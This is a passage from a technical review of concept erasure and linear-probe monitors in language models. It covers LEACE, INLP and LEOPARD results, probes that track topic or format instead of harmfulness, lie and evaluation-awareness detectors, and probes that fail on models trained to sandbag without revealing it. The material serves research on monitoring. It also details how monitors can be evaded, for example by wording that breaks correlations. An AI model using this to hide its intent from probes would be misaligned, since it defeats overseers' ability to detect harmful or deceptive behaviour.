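With the Gaussian similarity LEOPARD uses, the measured difference between the class distributions is zero only if they are identical. For the exclusive-or points, it is about 0.75 when the similarity has a width of 1, even though the two classes have the same average. A two-stage version of LEOPARD makes the class averages equal first.

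Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that edit hidden states with neural networks. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of nonlinear classifiers trained on the edited states. The LEOPARD rows use the two-stage version.

| | Gender, word vectors | Gender, biographies | Profession, biographies | Dialect, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 100.0 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
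| FaRM | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| LEOPARD, strong setting | 51.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 57.2 |
| LEOPARD, milder setting | – | 55.9 | 65.5 | – |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 |

LEOPARD removed gender slightly better than the earlier methods but was worse at removing dialect. It also lowered accuracy at predicting the tweets' sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%, compared with 73.9% for both FaRM and KRaM. On the biographies, erasing gender until it could be predicted only slightly better than by guessing reduced accuracy at predicting profession from 80.0% to 54.1%.

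A newer method loses much less task accuracy. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier recovered gender from biographies with an accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points above guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed between 73% and 75%. The classifiers again disagreed on a harder task, recovering dialect from tweets. A neural network reached 52.9%, compared with 50.1% for guessing, but a classifier that looks up the most similar training examples reached 57.3%. Testing with the network alone would have revealed less than half the leakage that the other classifier found.

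A test can also miss information because of the type of question it uses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examines unlearning, in which developers train a language model to lose specific knowledge. A common check uses a linear probe to read multiple-choice answers from the hidden states. The study instead trains a decoder at each layer to write out the supposedly forgotten answers, then tests it on new questions. It warns that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while such a decoder still recovers the answers from the model's hidden states.

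### Leakage within groups

A concept can seem to be gone from a whole dataset and still be easy to recover within each part of it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested seven erasure methods on images and text. They measured leakage on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect recovery), and compared methods only at settings where a linear probe on the whole dataset found leakage below 10. They then split each dataset by the task label, for example into surgeons and nurses, and trained a separate linear probe on each part. They also trained a nonlinear probe on the whole dataset.

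After LEACE, the leakage was:

| Dataset | Concept erased | Task label | Linear probes within each task class | Nonlinear probe on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Background | Land bird or water bird | 72 | 75 |
| Biographies | Gender | Surgeon or nurse | 95 | 98 |
| Tweets | Dialect | Whether the tweet mentioned a user | 38 | 55 |
| Online comments | Mentions of gender or sexual orientation | Toxic or not | 33 | 36 |

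A leakage of 95 means that the separate probes identified gender with almost 98% accuracy, averaged over men and women. Leakage was 99 before erasure, so LEACE barely reduced it within each profession.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are equally many surgeons and nurses, 90% of the surgeons are men, and 90% of the nurses are women. The hidden state contains p, which is +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse, and g, which is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The average state is (0.8, 1) for men and (−0.8, −1) for women. LEACE turns (p, g) into (p − 0.8g, 0), so the first number becomes:

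- 0.2 for a male surgeon and 1.8 for a female surgeon
- −1.8 for a male nurse and −0.2 for a female nurse

The average is now zero for both men and women, so by the theorem the linear erasure is perfect. But a threshold of 1 separates male from female surgeons without error, and a threshold of −1 does the same for nurses. LEACE had to subtract 0.8g from p to cancel the correlation between profession and gender, and this added gender information to the number that represents profession. Even a single threshold at zero identifies gender correctly for 90% of people. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the remaining 10% lie far on the wrong side.

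Methods designed for nonlinear erasure also left a good deal of information behind in Pont and Garth's tests. On the biographies, the nonlinear probe found a leakage of 77 after KRaM, 93 after Obliviator and 98 after LEOPARD. Saillenfest and Lemberger achieved much stronger erasure, but the two sets of results are compatible because Pont and Garth used only two professions and chose the settings that best preserved the task once *linear* leakage was low, which favours mild edits.

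Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that erasing a concept across a dataset can fail to erase it within one profession, and they proposed training each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. The problem matters for language models because later layers have information about the kind of request as well as its details, so a layer that can tell surgeons from nurses can apply the right threshold to each.

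### What perfect erasure would cost

An eraser that stopped every possible classifier would have to reduce the mutual information between the edited state and the concept to zero. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information such an edit could keep. Let X be the original state, A the concept and Z the edited state. The edit sees only X, so

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

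Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about the state that remains once the concept is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most that much information.

Suppose a model has eight equally likely hidden states, four for harmful requests and four for harmless ones. Identifying the state takes 3 bits of information, or 2 if we already know whether the request is harmful. A perfect eraser can keep 2 bits by merging each harmful state with a different harmless one. An edit that keeps 2.5 bits must retain at least half a bit about whether the request is harmful.

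In this example, perfect erasure removes only the one bit that the concept itself carries. The proof assumes a finite number of possible states, each belonging to only one concept group. Even then, no eraser can reach the limit on some datasets, because the states of the two groups may not pair up evenly. Finding the best pairing is computationally hard in general, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. The large drops in profession accuracy in the LEOPARD experiments therefore at least partly reflect the difficulty of finding a good edit, rather than an unavoidable loss.

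It is also hard to check that an edit has succeeded. *LEACE* points out that a hidden state could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form, which no practical classifier could decode. It also conjectures that no general method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data are generated.

### When the probe works

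Researchers removed the linear information in these erasure experiments, so the results do not show that a successful probe misses anything. In an unedited model, that information remains available to later layers, and models do use some of it. *LEACE* reports that removing linear part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

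The results show that a concept that a linear probe can read can also have a second, nonlinear copy. A linear eraser computes its output from the original hidden state, so anything a classifier recovers afterwards was already there. A linear probe could read gender perfectly from the original word vectors, and a small network could still recover it after INLP removed 35 directions. An edit confined to those directions would change the probe's reading and leave the second copy intact.

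A model would need little capacity to use such a copy. Four to eight softmax classes were enough to recover gender from BERT's states, and the multilayer perceptrons in a large language model have thousands of units in each layer. Erasure experiments on fixed hidden states cannot show whether ordinary training leads a model to rely on that copy.

*LEACE* leaves open whether a model trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly and so keep using it. A loss that rewards linear readability gives the model no incentive to hide the concept this way. But the loss doesn't penalize a nonlinear copy, so one that the model learned from its original task can survive alongside the readable version.

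In principle, a developer could rule out second copies by erasing the concept from everything except the monitored score. If the rest of the hidden state contained no information about harmfulness, any link between harmfulness and the model's decision would have to involve the score. Linear erasure cannot guarantee this, because the exclusive-or pattern survives it. Perfect erasure would, but harmful and harmless requests would then have to look the same in the rest of the hidden state. That is hard to reconcile with a useful model, because the details it needs to write a piece of code often reveal whether the code is an attack.

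## Whether a probe reads the concept or something correlated with it

INLP removes the direction a probe has learned, on the assumption that it represents only the concept. Monitors rely on the same assumption. If the harmful requests in the training data are mostly about hacking, a probe can score well by detecting hacking as a topic. It will then flag a security lecturer's questions and miss a request for help with a poison.

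Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly.

### Why a perfect probe tilts

The lemma assumes that the hidden state splits cleanly into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and task features, which serve the model's original task. It also assumes that the hidden states are fixed and that the probe is a maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary maximizes the margin, the distance to the nearest points. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training goes on long enough, because once every example is on the correct side, those nearest the boundary account for almost all the remaining loss.

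Suppose the hidden state has one concept number and one task number. The nearest harmful example is at (1, 0.5) and the nearest harmless one at (−1, −0.5). Further out are a harmful example at (3, −1) and a harmless one at (−3, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the concept, and its margin is 1. With weights (1, 0.5), the distance from the boundary to either of the nearest points is

(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118

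The outer points are 2.236 apart, so the margin is half that, 1.118. No other direction gives a larger margin, so a maximum-margin probe tilts about 27 degrees towards the task feature.

The general proof works the same way. If the probe tilts by a small angle θ, in radians, the distance to the nearest points becomes

cos θ + 0.5 sin θ ≈ 1 + 0.5θ − θ²/2

For a small enough tilt, the gain of 0.5θ exceeds the loss of θ²/2. Points further out may move closer to the boundary, but a small tilt still leaves them further from it than the nearest points. The lemma therefore requires only that the task features separate the *nearest* points by concept. In the example, the probe uses the task number even though it has the wrong sign for the two outer points.

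Both probes classify all four points correctly, as does any probe with a tilt between about −63 and 72 degrees. They disagree on new cases where the task number is large and has the opposite sign to the first coordinate. The tilted probe scores a harmful request at (1, −3) as −0.5, missing it, and a harmless request at (−1, 3) as 0.5, a false alarm. The upright probe classifies both correctly.

A perfect training score therefore does not determine which direction the monitor reads. If a developer trains a model to make harmfulness separable, the model could reduce the added loss just by making the topic of hacking more prominent in the hidden state. The lemma assumes fixed hidden states, so it does not predict how often a model trained together with its probe would do this.

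The size of the tilt also depends on scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that maximum-margin probes favour directions in which the hidden states vary most, because a small weight on a large number is enough to change the score. If only the nearest points, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), mattered, the maximum-margin probe would tilt 63 degrees from the first axis.

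One recommendation is to whiten the hidden states before fitting the probe. In a test on photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Whitening helps only if the misleading feature also varies a lot.

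### What happens as the correlation grows

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory with INLP on four datasets. For each, they trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so it would not learn to use the concept. They froze the classifier and erased the concept from its hidden states. If the probes had read only the concept, erasure would have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

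They also varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

| Dataset | Task | Concept erased | Task accuracy after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50%, at every level of correlation |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words | About 50%, unless there was no correlation |
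| Tweets (PAN16) | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless there was no correlation |
| Tweets (AAE) | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60%, unless there was no correlation |

On the synthetic text, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing only the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. The tilted projections had mixed length information into the features the classifier used.

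The final collapse overstates the problem for monitoring, because a monitor is a single probe on unedited states. Later probes have to use correlated features because, after several rounds, little else is left to predict the concept. The probe's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation breaks is a more direct measure. Kumar and colleagues divide this by the accuracy of a probe trained without the correlation and use the ratio's distance from 1 as a score. For example, accuracies of 45% and 90% give a score of 0.5. On the synthetic text, the score rose close to 1 in the early rounds at every level of correlation.

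They also trained models to defeat a concept probe. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that was higher when the concept and the task features were more strongly correlated, because the task features alone predict the concept with that accuracy. Similarly, if topic and harmfulness agree in 90% of a monitor's test examples, a probe that reads only the topic is 90% accurate on them.

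### What control tasks rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check for memorization in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels and used the same label for that word in every sentence. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

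A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. This favours linear probes, although the linear probe's score on the control task shows that it memorizes a good deal too.

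A probe can have high selectivity while reading something correlated with the target property. For example, a supposed harmfulness probe that actually reads topic would do well on the true labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Random labels are unrelated to both topic and harmfulness, so this control cannot show which of the two the probe reads. For monitors, Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

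A more specific control can test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by reading position. To test for this, the study shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. A probe that read only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 probes did better on the real ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

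A developer could check a harmfulness probe in the same way, by shuffling the labels within each topic. The data would need both harmful and harmless examples of every topic, and the developer would already have to suspect that the probe was reading topic rather than harmfulness.

### When the text gives nothing away

A probe may also rely on words that reveal the behaviour it is supposed to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Developers' instructions and the model's written reasoning often revealed the behaviour. Filtering out those tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

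They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89.

This weakens one of the main arguments for probes, that they can detect what the output hides. If a model writes that it plans to fail a test, a monitor that reads the text can also catch the plan. Probes are most valuable when the text doesn't reveal the plan, and an AUROC measured on examples where the model states its plan doesn't predict how well a probe will do in those cases. A probe trained on examples without such statements might still have found the information in the hidden states, so the results don't show that it was missing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also studied models that sandbagged without any sign in their text, and found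 that probes did relatively well compared with text-only methods, though the attacking team could make the probes raise false alarms.

*The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML study, removed the most telling words from prompts used to test malicious-intent probes. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes now usually ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones, presumably because they associated the remaining words with harmless prompts.

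Other evidence suggests that probes detect more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The Llama 3.1 8B probe's accuracy fell from 94% on the main test to 60% on these requests, while three classifiers that used only the text fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probe had learned something beyond the wording, but it had also relied on the wording for much of its original score.

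### Probes that detect the format

A probe can also detect the layout of a prompt instead of the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the information that could be predicted from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

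The test cannot show that the probe read only the format, as the paper concludes. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the part of the hidden states that the benchmark's name predicts makes the averages for the three types roughly equal. By the *LEACE* theorem, a linear probe then has almost nothing left to use, whatever it used before. The original 100% accuracy is just as uninformative, because no example in the data could distinguish a probe for deduction from a probe for one benchmark's style.

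Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a better design to study probes that detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova added conversational prompts from a test dataset and chat requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each group that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests. Standard training used only the original two groups, while paired training used all four.

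| Prompts | Intended label | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting chat requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

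The success of paired training is less certain. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset and a single model did all the rewriting, so the probe may have learned to recognize the sources. Both probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as ordinary use. A probe that had learned the concept of a test should have classified at least some of them as tests.

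### Breaking the correlation in the training data

Correlated features do no harm while the correlation holds. They can even help, because a tilted probe has a wider margin, so small random changes to a hidden state are less likely to push it across the boundary. If new attacks resemble those in the training data, a monitor that relies partly on their topic will still catch them. But attackers choose their own wording and have a strong incentive to break the correlation. Google's probe did badly on attacks rewritten as stories, which fits this pattern, although there could be other reasons.

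A developer can instead break the correlation before attackers do. Suppose we add two points to the two-number example, a harmful one at (1, −0.5) and a harmless one at (−1, 0.5). Any tilt now brings two of the four nearest points closer to the boundary, so the upright probe has the widest margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept occupies a single number, the probe tilts *only* if the task features separate the nearest points by concept. The two added points prevent that separation.

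To create counterfactual data, a developer pairs each harmful request about hacking with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary, and pairs each harmless request about cooking with a harmful one in the same way. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that training on contrasting pairs made intent probes much more robust in a small pilot.

Balancing the existing data takes less work. One method that Holstege and colleagues test refits the probe on equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and correlated attribute. But balancing the whole dataset may not stop the probe from tilting, because the tilt depends on whether the examples nearest the boundary are balanced. The original four points were already balanced, since the sign of the task number matched the label for two of them and not for the other two, and the best probe still tilted.

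Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that better training data can help, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They suspected that lie detectors do not distinguish honesty from obedience, because models usually learn to be truthful and to follow instructions at the same time. To separate the two, they gave Llama 3.3 70B simple sums and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. A truth probe should score the correct answer higher. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they usually scored the wrong answer higher. The exception had an AUROC of 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests.

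They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including questions with instructions to give a false answer. Answering those questions truthfully means disobeying the instructions, just as the added points in the two-number example reverse the task feature. The new probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test, while an earlier probe trained on very similar data without those instructions had scored 0.105.

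The improvement partly carried over to false statements that models made while playing characters such as flat-earthers. The tests placed true and false answers after the same character description. The new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the earlier one. Across three models, it never scored below 0.900 on these tests.

The new training data was designed to break the correlation that the brackets test targeted, so the perfect score on that test is unsurprising. The score is not evidence that the probe avoids correlations the researchers did not think of. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that counterfactual data works only as well as its examples cover the ways the unwanted feature can appear. Von Klinski and colleagues found that one of the earlier probes on Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect on all three of their tests for known correlations, yet scored 0.171 when true and false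 answers followed the same character description. Some other feature they had not identified was still misleading it.

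## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that detects harmfulness itself, rather than something correlated with it, may read information the model doesn't use. Correlational probing tests whether a classifier can recover a concept from the hidden states, while causal probing changes the concept inside the model and checks whether the output changes. Fairness researchers face the same question about whether medical imaging models use patients' race.

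### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Let v be the direction a probe reads, scaled to length 1, so that v·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. Researchers mainly use three edits:

- Ablation removes that component, so h becomes h − (v·h)v.
- Swapping copies the component from a run on another prompt, so h becomes h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the other run's hidden state.
- Steering adds a fixed amount, so h becomes h + αv, where the researcher chooses α.

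If ablation leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the concept, or it may use a second copy that the edit missed. Later layers can also restore what the edit removed. Removing harmfulness from the last token at layer 20 leaves it in the earlier tokens, and attention at layer 21 can copy it back from them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the first layer of their robot model, the readings at later layers stayed the same. Those layers may have restored the information, or they may never have relied on the first layer's copy.

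Ablation can also change the output without showing that the model uses the probed concept. If a harmfulness probe's direction partly aligns with topic, as Kumar and colleagues' lemma predicts, removing that direction also removes some information about the request's topic, and the answer may change because of that loss. Researchers often remove random directions for comparison, which controls for general damage but not for the loss of a specific correlated feature.

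A swap is gentler because the value it copies occurred in another run. But it can still create a combination that no prompt produces, and Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work warning that such edits can activate pathways the network never normally uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x and y. The model ignores x, which is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. On every ordinary prompt y is 0, but the model would write attack code if y rose above 0.5. A researcher copies the value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a harmful run, (1, 0), into a harmless run, (−1, 0). This adds (1, 1), so the state becomes (0, 1) and the model writes attack code. The swap seems to show that the model uses this direction, but on ordinary prompts only x varies along it, and the model ignores x.

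Steering is more prone to this error because researchers can make α as large as they like. Successful steering shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it ordinarily does.

### Amnesic probing and its critics

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) were the first to clearly separate a probe's accuracy from a concept's importance. They erased what a probe had identified from a language model's hidden states and measured how much worse the model performed. Tiwari and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a conventional probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property it detects.

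The method's weakness is the erasure step. Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which Kumar and colleagues later showed also removes features correlated with the concept. A large drop in performance could therefore come from losing those features rather than the concept itself. Tiwari and colleagues also cite later work arguing that an intervention must be complete, removing all of the concept, and selective, leaving everything else intact. With INLP these goals conflict, because extra rounds remove more of the concept and more of everything else.

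Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, developed measures of both that use the model's own next-word probabilities instead of a second classifier. They first show why correlation makes completeness hard to measure. Suppose 30% of verbs in a language are "walk", always plural, and 70% are "goes", always singular. If a model stores grammatical number in one direction and an edit removes exactly that direction, the rest of the hidden state still shows which verb is coming. The verb determines the number, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. A simple test would therefore wrongly indicate that the erasure had failed.

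To solve this, they pair the concept part of one hidden state with the remaining part of another, chosen independently. In the example, "walk" then occurs with singular and plural settings in the same proportions as "goes", so the remaining part no longer reveals grammatical number.

They applied this test to the directions LEACE finds in versions of GPT-2 and in Llama 2. On average, removing the concept part eliminated 64% of the model's information about the concept, and the concept part alone retained 50%. The retained share was 52% in GPT-2 Large and 55% in Llama 2 for the number of English verbs, and 34% for the gender of French adjectives. For opinions in restaurant reviews, it ranged from 9% to 97%. Setting the direction by hand controlled verb number in both models but not French gender.

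These measurements come from the hidden state that produces the next word, and they quantify information by its effect on the model's own probabilities. A monitor on the LEACE direction would therefore typically capture only part of what the model uses. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the rest was missing because correlations had skewed the LEACE direction or because the model encodes some of the concept nonlinearly.

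### Accurate probes with inert weights

A swap can also fail when the model does use the concept. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a prompt about one person and copied in the component along a birth-year probe's direction from a prompt about another. If the model used that component, its predicted decade of birth should have moved towards the second person's. With the plain least-squares probe, the average squared error from the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 7.1. They chose the penalty strength that made the swaps work best.

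For comparison, they also trained a direction only on the outcomes of swaps, ignoring how well it could be read. It reached 6.4. The penalized probe was 26 degrees from this direction, and the plain probe was 85 degrees from it.

The explanation is in the formula for a probe's weights. If the directions in the hidden state are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

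where λ is the strength of the penalty, n is the number of examples, and λ = 0 gives the plain probe. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1. It ignores a much quieter direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The plain probe gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10, so its weights point almost entirely along the direction the model ignores. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points along the direction the model uses.

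A swap can fail even when a monitor's score tracks something the model uses, so a failed swap is weaker evidence against the monitor than it might seem. In the example, 96% of the variation in the plain probe's score comes from the direction the model uses, because the other direction barely varies. But when two runs differ by 4 along the used direction and by 0.02 along the other, a swap along the plain probe's weights moves the activation by only 0.003 along the used direction, so the edit has no effect.

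A developer could test the monitor more fairly by moving the hidden state the way it moves when the concept changes, for example along the difference between the average harmful and harmless states. A probe with a very large penalty points in nearly this direction. But this direction doesn't always work best, since the swaps in Llama-2-7B became less effective when the penalty was raised beyond an intermediate value.

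### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct shows the same difference between a probe's weights and its score. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "true" or "false". At layer 20, the truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They broke each hidden state into components with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

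h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is one of 16,384 fixed directions, and f is the amount of that direction in this hidden state. The probe's score is roughly the sum of f × (w·d), so one ranking orders the components by the size of w·d. A second ranking orders them by how strongly a small change in f would alter the model's preference for "true" over "false". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 components. This overlap is small, but chance alone would produce fewer than one shared component on average.

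The next step was to remove components and count how many answers changed. The table gives averages over five random samples of statements.

| Removed at layer 20 | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 components that contribute most to its score in practice | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 components high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
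| 16 components the probe weights most heavily | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 components the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random components | 0.8% | 0.2% |

As the set of shared components grew, the percentage of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 components, then fell to 10% with all 126 because the lowest-ranked ones pushed answers in the opposite direction. When the researchers ranked components on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed: shared components changed 12.2% of answers, and components that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%.

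The 12% overlap makes the probe look worse than it is, because the first ranking doesn't account for how much of each component is present. A heavily weighted component contributes little to the score if it is rarely present. The components that actually made up the score affected the answers almost as much as the whole direction did, so the model does use some of what this probe reads.

Removing the probe's entire direction left 82% of the model's answers unchanged. Before any edit in one test, the model answered "true" to 710 of 800 statements, and 40% of its answers were factually correct. An honest model would have scored near 100%, and a model that followed the instruction to be wrong would have scored near 0%. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers were only loosely related to whether the statements were true.

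These results come from one model, one layer and one task. The dictionary's reconstructions also missed about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states. Counting changed answers leaves out edits that made the model less confident without reversing its answer.

### Steering towards answers that cannot be read

The opposite pattern, in which information controls the output but nobody can read it, would be more worrying for monitoring. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for it using function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one for naming capital cities, he averaged the hidden states for prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. He then added the result to the hidden state on new prompts.

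To check whether the answer was readable without steering, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's final layer to an earlier hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. He counted an answer as readable if it was in the top ten. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering and reading both worked in 58 of the 72 cases. Steering alone worked in ten, reading alone in three, and neither worked in one. For capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the lens found it for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer.

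"Not decodable" is too strong a description of the ten cases, because a small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of them. Steering also counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. This makes steering look better by comparison, especially on the task of giving a word's first letter, where the right answer is a single character.

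A simpler explanation than hidden information is that the probe may be trained to detect the wrong thing. Nadaf argues that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. Adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts them all in one direction, so a linear probe along that direction would easily detect the instruction if the shift were large compared with ordinary variation. For capital cities, the best layer for adding the vector was on average between the sixth and the seventh of 32, while readable answers on other tasks first appeared at layer 22 or later. A probe trained to recognize the finished answer could therefore find nothing at layer 10, even though the instruction that determines the answer is already present.

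### Harm monitors and the decision to refuse

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied harmfulness in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed template text between the request and the reply. Earlier research had found that the first position reflects whether a request is harmful and the second reflects whether the model will refuse it. A monitor called Latent Guard builds on that finding by comparing each hidden state with the average harmful state and the average harmless one.

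They used disagreements between models about what to refuse, instead of editing hidden states. The test uses prompts that only one of two models, A and B, refuses. If the monitors on both models measured only how harmful the text looks, they would give the same scores. If those scores ranked A's refusals above B's with an AUROC of 0.7, they would rank B's above A's with an AUROC of 0.3, and the two would add up to 1. A total above 1 means that each monitor follows its own model's decisions.

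Latent Guard's total exceeded 1 by a median of only 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For the model's own probability of opening with a refusal phrase, which directly measures how it is about to respond, the excess was 0.45. The harm signal at the end of the request is thus largely independent of the decision, while the later signal follows it.

This evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model ignores the earlier signal. The model might combine that signal with others, such as how legitimate the request sounds, so that harmfulness influences the decision without determining it. The probe's reading would then be little help in predicting which of two equally alarming requests the model will refuse.

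#### Comparison with text classifiers and refusals

They then tested how well each signal detects harm on 2,248 rewritten requests. The harmful ones contained slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, and many of the harmless ones contained alarming words. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests each detector caught.

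| Detector | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, 2,000 training examples per class | End of request | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, same examples | End of request | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier, same examples | Text | 23.9% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings, same examples | Text | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text | 39.5% |
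| Latent Guard, 100 training examples per class | Just before the reply | 43.9% |

The linear probe at the end of the request did no better than a text classifier trained on the same examples, or than checking whether the model refused. In 12 of the 15 models, the reading just before the reply caught more than the refusals did. Of 38 detectors that read hidden states, only those closely tied to the model's decision clearly beat its refusals.

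Part of that advantage arises because the study identified refusals by set phrases, so it recorded some refusals that were worded differently as answers. When Mishra and colleagues had 135 supposed answers to harmful requests audited, only 13 gave harmful help. The later reading also picks up near-refusals, in which the model leaned towards refusing but then gave a cautious or partial reply.

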